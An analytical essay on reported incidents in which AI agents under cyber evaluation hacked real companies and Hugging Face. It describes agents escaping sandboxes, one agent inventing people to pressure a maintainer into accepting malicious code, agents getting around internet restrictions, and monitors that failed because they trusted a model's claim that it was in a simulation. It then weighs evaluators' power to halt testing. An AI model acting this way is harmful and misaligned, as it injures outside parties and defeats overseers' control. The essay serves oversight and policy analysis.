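Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. As in one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Google says the model stopped in all three cases when it identified the systems as real.

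Irregular says the AI labs concerned learned of the problem in late July, about two months after the test (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). Google told the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified the authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). But Google confirmed the incidents publicly only after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

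Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Even if the three companies were not harmed, disclosure could have let other developers using the same contractor check their own tests sooner.

Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and The Record reported in August that Meta had confirmed Irregular's involvement. It is unclear when the breach happened, who noticed it or how it ended. OpenAI has also acknowledged an incident in an Irregular test and says the incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

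### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute had given its agents internet access so it could measure what a capable attacker might do. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

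On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began checking within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. No other tester responded as quickly, and the staff evidently had the authority to act. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents during the test. The first unsanctioned action had happened up to three days earlier.

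When a developer halts its own tests, outside testers who already have the model may carry on. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on July 23. The institute's agents started misbehaving on July 25, and Anthropic's model was responsible for most of it. Anthropic did not announce its halt until July 30, and neither organisation has said in its public account whether Anthropic warned the institute.

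The institute is a capable public body with no fee at stake, but its test still put strangers at risk. Developers, contractors and governments that run tests like this can all cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent.

### Who was responsible for containment?

At OpenAI and the UK institute, the organisation that ran the test also had to contain it. At Anthropic, the responsibility was split. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied had it. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two and says better checks on either side could have prevented the incidents. It says it is fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

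That is a generous way to approach repairs, but it doesn't establish who had agreed to do what, and the contracts are not public. OpenAI was less generous and blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that internet access was unintentionally available and that its staff failed to spot that an invented company name matched a real website. It disabled the affected evaluation after working on the problem with one of its customers. It plans to agree on each test's set-up and assumptions with customers and write them down, which suggests that the previous process left room for confusion.

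By September 2025, OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for several models, and Anthropic and the British government used one of its frameworks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Irregular says that a typical evaluation involves thousands of simulations or more and takes 48 to 72 hours. That presumably leaves little time to check that the environment is sealed.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's postmortem inadequate. The postmortem gives no total number of incidents, no dates, and no names of people responsible for fixing the problems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

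Irregular's account conflicts on one point with what Anthropic, a customer, has published. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that the disclosures therefore do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. An open internet connection could have caused them all, but the companies that the models broke into would reasonably count them separately.

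When the criticism appeared in August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators. The new state laws on AI auditors had not taken effect, so Irregular was subject to ordinary laws on hacking and data protection but otherwise answered mainly to the developers that hired it.

### How late the testers found out

Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to intervene. But Anthropic discovered the April breach about three months later and the January one at least six months later, when the runs were already over. Giving an outside evaluator the power to stop those tests would have made no difference unless the evaluator was also watching them.

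In the case of the June alert at OpenAI, staff knew about the activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and decided to let the test run, so faster detection would not have helped much. A rule that automatically ends a test when agents go outside their assigned systems might have helped.

Irregular argues that its incidents were hard to detect. Test records are full of attacks because the model has been asked to attack, and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. The real breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that detecting such breaches seemed like a problem to solve before offering to test anyone's models.

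A low rate per run is also less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in a batch of 5,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^5,000 ≈ 19%

This treats the runs as independent, but they were not, since four of the six hit the same company. Still, a firm that runs thousands of simulations for each customer should expect rare events.

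Live monitoring looks like the best remedy. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the incidents and found that those able to block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But it built these monitors after learning of the incidents, so the test was fairly easy. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

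### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them, and some of their accounts have changed. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour. It later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. In its July post, Anthropic said that one model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In the later assessment, it added that the same model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

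Anthropic revised its account and, after finding the fourth case, searched roughly 481 million records. It found nothing else as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks, with wide access to records and permission for staff to share confidential information. The UK institute said it intended to have METR review its incident too, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

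Other developers may have had similar incidents and never looked for them, or found them and kept quiet. Google's silence until the press report shows that this is possible. Engadget also reports that OpenAI's agents hacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, and that OpenAI disclosed this much later. A developer that reports many incidents may therefore be more careful than one that reports none.

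The cases also cannot show how often tests go wrong. At the UK institute, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with a tiny fraction of a percent in Anthropic's count. The two rates can't be meaningfully averaged. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access, some of its instructions wrongly led agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. It also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

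The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. More have followed, but several involve the same contractor and the same underlying fault, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern than unrelated faults at as many companies would be.

### The pauses that followed

Anthropic halted its external hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its internal ones more briefly. By August 31 both were running again, under conditions it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices:

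- Run tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for ways around it.
- Tell the model explicitly what it may attack and where it must not go.
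- Monitor each run as it happens, end it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a human.

The last condition requires an outside evaluator to halt its own test. This is a modest form of stop authority, since it doesn't let the evaluator halt anything the developer is doing. The conditions also allow for internet access if Anthropic and the evaluator decide they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

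These are sensible precautions, and most of them could have been taken before July. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that "what this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some remained paused until staff could review them by hand or install better monitoring.

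On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. In August it announced a broader two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

OpenAI had to stop again a few weeks later, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions on September 20. It ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI kept the decision to resume training for itself, saying it would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

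## Should evaluators have the power to halt testing?

Outside evaluators can halt the tests they run themselves. No American or British law lets them halt anything else, and neither do the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced for their embedded evaluators. How much more power they should have depends on what they would be stopping. Ending one hacking test would cost a developer little money, but blocking the release of a flagship model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

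### Four powers and who holds them

| Power to stop | Who holds it now | Outside evaluator's role |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own test | The evaluator, and the developer, which can withdraw access | Decides |
| A developer's test or training run | The developer's managers | Can advise |
| Internal deployment | The developer's managers | Can advise |
| Release | The developer's managers and board, and in the EU the European Commission | Can advise |

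METR accepted responsibility for its own tests early on. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a document from when METR was called ARC Evals, the group committed to imposing risks on society only if they were small compared with the risks from AI developers and brought proportionate benefits. It set up the committee to hold itself accountable.

When a contractor builds a test environment for a developer, their contract should name someone at each organisation who can end a run without the other organisation's agreement.

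Developers decide whether to stop their own tests and training runs. Most have published a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if its models become dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal group advises, executives decide, and a board committee can halt a release. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to hold back a model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to holding back if a competitor has already gone ahead, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the change, thinks the earlier commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

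Outsiders have even less influence over internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the compliance framework the company published alongside its main policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly safety decisions, including the delay of Mythos. The list shows that Anthropic sometimes holds back a model, but not that anyone else could force it to.

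#### Article 93

In Europe, a public authority, the European Commission, has some of this power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised serious, substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

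The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses access under Article 92. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 93 is much better suited to stopping a release than stopping a test. Its strongest measures apply to models on the market, and the Act largely exempts the research, testing and development done beforehand. The Commission could probably get a dangerous model withdrawn from sale in Europe, but it would struggle to end the hacking test in which the model first misbehaved. An expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model can only report what they find, because the Commission decides what action to take.

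#### American and British law, and the contracts

The new laws in California, Illinois and New York do not give auditors the power to halt testing. An Illinois auditor who finds a violation records it in a report. In Britain, only the regulator that MPs have proposed would be able to pause dangerous work. Congress might make it harder for anyone to intervene. Calvin says a draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would set a very high bar for the executive branch to block a company from developing or deploying its systems.

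A developer could give an evaluator the power to halt testing by contract, without waiting for a law. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) complains that Anthropic could have given a real auditor enforceable powers, but that it could revoke any authority METR had. The terms Anthropic published a month later protect METR's right to publish, but they don't address the complaint about authority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a way to narrow the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems, which evaluators can do without the power to stop anything.

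### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose a developer is training a model on computer tasks, and an evaluator sees signs that its agents may have got into other companies' systems. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Halting the run for two days to investigate would waste $10 million, roughly the price of renting 100,000 AI chips for 48 hours at $2 an hour each. If the agents really are attacking other companies and nobody stops them, they will cause $490 million in damage.

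Call the cost of a needless halt *C*, the loss if harm occurs *L*, and the chance of harm *p*. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it wastes money only if there was no danger. Halting is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

which here is 10 / (10 + 490) = 2%.

The developer has a higher threshold because other people bear most of the damage. If it would pay only $90 million of the loss, its threshold is 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%. At a 5% chance of harm, a halt avoids an expected loss of $24.5 million at an expected cost of $9.5 million, so it is worthwhile overall. But the developer's share of that expected loss is only $4.5 million, so it has a financial reason to continue.

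An evaluator with the power to halt testing could be too quick or too slow to use it. If it bears none of *C*, it loses nothing by halting at the slightest doubt, so its threshold is zero. If the developer picks and pays it, it may be far too reluctant to halt. Suppose a needless halt would cost the evaluator $16 million in future fees, as an adverse report did in the earlier example, while a disaster it failed to stop would cost it all $18 million it expects to earn. Its threshold would then be 16 / (16 + 18), so it would halt only if it put the chance of disaster above about 47%.

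The conflict of interest matters much less when halting is cheap. Stopping a single hacking test might waste only $50,000. If the possible damage is the same, stopping is worthwhile for everyone together when the chance of that damage is above about 0.01%, and for the developer alone when it is above about 0.06%. In either case, it makes sense to stop at almost any real sign of danger. This is a reason to give evaluators authority over tests first, since a developer gives up little by agreeing to it.

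The formula assumes that a halt would prevent the harm and that someone can estimate the harm's probability. Two competent evaluators could read the same logs and put that probability at 1% and 10%, which would lead them to opposite decisions in the training example.

### The case for

An evaluator that can halt a test directly can act sooner than one that needs permission. As Axios noted after the Hugging Face attack, some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday and lost their access on the Monday. If an evaluator had noticed them on Saturday night but needed approval from a manager and then an executive, it might not have got agreement until the attack was over. Acting sooner would also require the evaluator to watch the test live, which few evaluators do.

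A developer also has commercial reasons to continue, and it judges for itself whether it has crossed its own limits. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's cautious November review, writing that in her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat. Neither METR's review nor Cotra's reading required Anthropic to stop anything.

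Developers can also change their limits. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training a model that needed its third safety level, it would define the fourth, including the tests that would give early warning of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without having published those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. A company that can rewrite its stopping rule when the rule becomes inconvenient is less constrained by it than an outsider might think, although there can be good reasons to revise a policy written before anyone had much experience.

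*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay posted on an internet forum, goes further, arguing that evaluations make sense only where regulations require action on worrying results, and that no such regulations exist. A commenter objected that regulations do exist and that evaluators helped bring them about. Laws on frontier AI do now exist, but most require companies to write, publish or report things, and only Article 93 comes close to making a developer stop.

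Developers have some reason to stop without outside pressure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls a model going rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In the example, that risk is the $90 million the developer would pay, which is enough to make a sensible company halt at a 15% chance of harm but not at 5%.

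### The case against

#### False alarms

Evaluators can be wrong about danger, and they have no agreed way to settle disputes about it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that more things can make results vary when evaluators test many agents together than when they test one model. "It's a mess," she said. Much of the evidence in METR's November study had several plausible interpretations, and METR says researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

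Halting can be right even if most alarms are false. If only one alarm in 20 is right, the chance of harm is 5%, above the 2% threshold in the example. False alarms are a much stronger objection to blocking a release for months than to stopping a test for an afternoon. Developers can also misjudge the same ambiguous evidence, by continuing when they should stop.

#### Liability

An evaluator with the power to halt testing is more exposed to lawsuits than one that only gives advice. A developer that lost $10 million to a needless halt might sue. Paying for seven such losses would use up nearly all of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced this year, leaving almost nothing for research. If the evaluator chose not to halt and people were harmed, they could sue too, because American courts can hold someone who takes on a safety task liable to outsiders for doing it carelessly.

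A contract could remove much of the evaluator's legal risk. The developer could agree not to sue over halts made in good faith and to cover claims from outsiders. A law could offer similar protection. Complete immunity would go too far, since an evaluator that nobody could sue would have less reason to check its evidence before halting a test.

#### No public mandate

Curi reports that critics already distrust evaluators with ties to effective altruism. Those critics would object more strongly if the evaluators could halt the work of American companies. SE Gyges has the opposite objection, that the proposed oversight is too weak. Bank regulators work for the government and banks cannot opt out of them, whereas METR is a private group that Anthropic can remove.

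How an evaluator was chosen matters most when the developer has not agreed to give it the power to halt. A company can let anyone it likes stop its own tests. But blocking a release against the company's will is a decision about the public interest, and an evaluator chosen by a rival, a donor or the company itself has a weak claim to make that decision.

Evaluators have not always wanted an oversight role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped that governments, laboratories and others would use its methods. METR has taken on much more since then, but being good at measuring risk does not necessarily make an organisation good at deciding how much risk other people should accept.

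#### Less candour from staff

An engineer might tell an embedded evaluator about a worrying result over lunch, but keep quiet if the evaluator could halt her team's training run. Nobody has measured this effect at an AI company, but aviation has taken it seriously for decades. In the 1970s, the US aviation regulator wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the regulator had NASA collect the reports.

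How much less candid engineers become with evaluators probably depends on how much the evaluators can stop. An engineer has little reason to fear an evaluator who can only end a test that has exceeded its limits, and may even welcome that power. If the evaluator could also halt training or release, every conversation would be riskier for the engineer. One solution is to let the embedded evaluators investigate and have someone else decide whether to halt the work.

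#### Pressure to hire lenient evaluators

The power to halt testing would let an evaluator do more harm to a developer's business, so the developer would gain more by choosing a lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie cite evidence of bias toward leniency among financial auditors, even though auditors cannot halt their clients' work.

A developer should not be able to choose or dismiss an evaluator that has power over its releases. The US ethics committees that review medical research on people have a similar power, because they can suspend a study linked to unexpected serious harm. But some of these committees are private businesses that the researchers choose and pay. In a sting revealed in 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asked three of these businesses to approve a study of a fictitious surgical gel. Two refused, but Coast IRB approved it. A real company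 with a bad study could have hired Coast and ignored the others.

#### Checking its own decisions

If an auditor also decides whether a training run may continue, its next audit will partly be a review of its own decision.

Developers might also treat an evaluator's failure to object as approval. If METR could have blocked a release and did not, the developer would probably say so in its launch announcement. But a lack of worrying results is weak evidence that a model is safe. Any contract that grants stop authority should state that not using it does not imply endorsement.

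### How other fields stop dangerous work

Four established arrangements divide the job of watching from the job of stopping in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Trigger | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket range safety | A range safety officer, or an automatic system on the rocket | The rocket breaks a safety limit set before launch | None during flight |
| Data monitoring committee in a drug trial | The trial's sponsor, on the committee's advice | Interim results, often with statistical limits agreed beforehand | None needed, since the sponsor can reject the advice |
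| US clinical hold | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Unreasonable and significant risk to patients, or too little information to judge it | The sponsor can answer the objections, then go to more senior officials |
| Resident bank examiners | The agency that employs them | Unsafe practices or broken rules | Review within the agency, then the courts for formal orders |

#### Rockets

The range safety officer is the closest match to an evaluator with the power to halt testing. At US government launch sites, this officer, who does not work for the launch company, has traditionally followed each flight and destroyed any rocket that threatened people on the ground. Engineers work out the limits before launch, and the officer applies them in seconds, without having to decide whether the rocket is well designed or the mission worthwhile.

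SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used an automatic system since 2017. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position with the limits and destroys the rocket if necessary, without waiting for a human to decide. On the first full test flight of the company's Starship, in April 2023, the automatic system fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, much longer than planned. AI developers should likewise test their stopping mechanisms. When OpenAI shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, it missed one checkpoint.

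#### Drug trials

A data monitoring committee sees results that the people running the trial usually cannot, including which patients received the drug. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients reported 82 deaths among those taking the drug with a statin, compared with 51 among those taking the statin alone. The difference had crossed a limit agreed in advance. Pfizer stopped the trial within about a day, although it had spent roughly $800 million on the drug.

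The committee could only advise the sponsor, which had a great deal of money at stake. The sponsor still followed its advice because the trigger, a count of deaths, was clear and a refusal would have been very hard to defend. AI evaluators rarely have evidence that simple. Sponsors usually choose and pay committee members, so this is also a case where client selection did not prevent an unwelcome recommendation.

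The FDA can stop a drug trial without the consent of the company sponsoring it. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must normally wait 30 days after applying, during which the FDA can impose a clinical hold to keep the trial from starting. It can also suspend a trial already running. Unless patients face an immediate and serious danger, it tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first. It must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing a hold, and must answer the sponsor's full response within 30 days of receiving it. The sponsor has to supply missing safety information, so uncertainty about the risk counts against going ahead. Frontier AI developers in the United States face no such burden.

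#### Banks

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits its comparison with resident bank examiners is imperfect. An individual examiner cannot close a bank, but the examiner's agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in urgent cases the order takes effect before a full hearing.

Examiners can also see trouble and fail to stop it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The supervisors' agency had the legal power that METR lacks, but did not use it quickly or forcefully enough.

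Only the range safety officer both watches the dangerous activity and can stop it. In that job, harm comes within seconds and the conditions for stopping can be measured. In drug trials and banking, decisions are slower and the evidence is more disputed, and the experts closest to the evidence advise someone else, who decides. If AI evaluation follows this pattern, an evaluator should be able to end a test when its AI agents leave the systems assigned to them, but should not decide alone whether a finished model is too dangerous to sell.

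### Arrangements short of a veto

#### Automatic triggers

A developer and an evaluator can agree before a test on the events that will end it. These might include an agent contacting an address outside the test network, using credentials it was not given, or continuing after its monitor fails. If one of these happens, the software stops the run and alerts both organisations, so neither has to persuade the other to halt the test. After a false alarm, they only have to restart the test.

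Developers have tried triggers at a larger scale too. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer agrees to act, for example by pausing training, if a model reaches a set level of ability. Sixteen companies signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It is hard to establish that a model has reached the level. Software can detect whether an agent has opened a connection, but not whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated research at Anthropic, a question METR took 11 weeks to study.

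Automatic triggers therefore work best for tests and for clearly forbidden actions in training. For broader thresholds, an outside evaluator could at least decide whether the condition has been met. If it has, the agreed response would follow automatically. The developer should not be able to change the threshold during the run. An agent might learn to avoid a trigger it knows about, so evaluators would also have to keep some of their monitoring secret from the models.

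#### A short hold

An evaluator could have the right to pause a test or training run for 48 hours while people outside the project examine the evidence. The pause would end automatically unless someone with more authority extended it. A training run can resume from its latest checkpoint, so the developer mainly loses time and computing capacity, and it can use some of that capacity for other work.

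If that reduced the cost of a needless pause in the example from $10 million to $2 million, the threshold would fall from 2% to about 0.4%. Evidence too weak to justify a long hold can therefore justify a short one. But the calculation works only if investigators can find out within 48 hours whether the danger is real. They probably could for a suspected break-in, by checking logs and calling the possible victim. But 48 hours is too short to settle whether a model has hidden aims, a question evaluators may fail to answer even after months.

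Repeated holds would amount to a veto. Limiting each evaluator to three holds a year would make it choose them carefully, and publishing the outcome of every hold would show whether the evaluator was calling them needlessly. The developer could ask for a new evaluator after several needless holds, but a neutral body should decide, because otherwise the developer could remove an evaluator for a justified hold.

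A short hold on a release is harder to arrange. Two days may be enough to check whether a promised safeguard is on, but not to rerun a serious evaluation. The FDA's waiting period works because it comes before the trial starts and companies plan for it. A similar fixed waiting period, starting when evaluators receive the final model, would cost less than an unexpected stop on launch day.

#### Halt or explain

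Under this arrangement, an evaluator recommends a halt, and managers must either comply within a set time or give the board written reasons for refusing. The company still makes the decision, but managers can no longer ignore the warning without the board knowing. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants embedded evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with boards, and the White House Accord promises a board committee that could receive the explanations.

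A written refusal could also give the developer more reason to halt. If the agents later caused harm, victims could show a court that managers had received a specific warning and rejected it. Suppose this raised the developer's expected share of the loss in the example from $90 million to $290 million. Its threshold for halting would fall from 10% to 10 / (10 + 290), or about 3.3%, much closer to the 2% that is best for everyone.

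Boards are imperfect judges because directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the managers whose decision they are reviewing. They also have to consider investors. The evaluator should therefore be able to see the explanation, reply to it, and eventually disclose publicly that it recommended a halt. The process is too slow for an attack in progress, unless the rule is to halt first and explain any decision to restart. It suits the evidence from internal deployment better than an automatic trigger would, because a problem there may develop over weeks.

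#### Referral to a regulator

The evaluator could report a serious danger to a public authority with the power to halt testing. This answers the objection that evaluators lack a mandate, since an official accountable to elected politicians would make the decision and the developer could appeal to a court. Embedded evaluators would supply evidence that the authority could not easily gather alone.

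The EU has part of such a system. The AI Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office can then investigate, and the Commission can eventually use Article 93, which could lead to the model's withdrawal. This process could take weeks or months, so it would do little against a two-day hacking attack, but it could help if a model remained dangerous after release.

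The United States has no equivalent authority for frontier models, and its testing centre would need more staff to become one. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would set aside $300 million for the centre's safety tests, according to a post on the personal blog *AI Confidential* (joebot.xyz). Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create oversight independent of the laboratories. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that it would also create a market for verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to the field. More qualified people would help any of these arrangements, but a larger market would still leave open who can order a halt.

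In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), who audits AI systems, proposes measures short of a halt. She thinks a general pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first. She instead wants developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and let independent auditors examine their testing environments, none of which would require anyone to slow down.

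In one case from her own work, a university's chatbot had opened students' personal records that it didn't need, and the engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it. A regulator that never hears about near misses like this cannot tell when a more serious one deserves a halt. But if it only collects reports, it could end up like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who had a long list of problems and didn't act on them in time. August's proposals would work better alongside a power to order a temporary stop.

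Evaluators would also need permission to make a referral. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything they see could prevent them from warning an authority about a danger inside the company. Developers could add an exception now for reports to regulators, even in countries where no regulator yet has the power to act on such reports.
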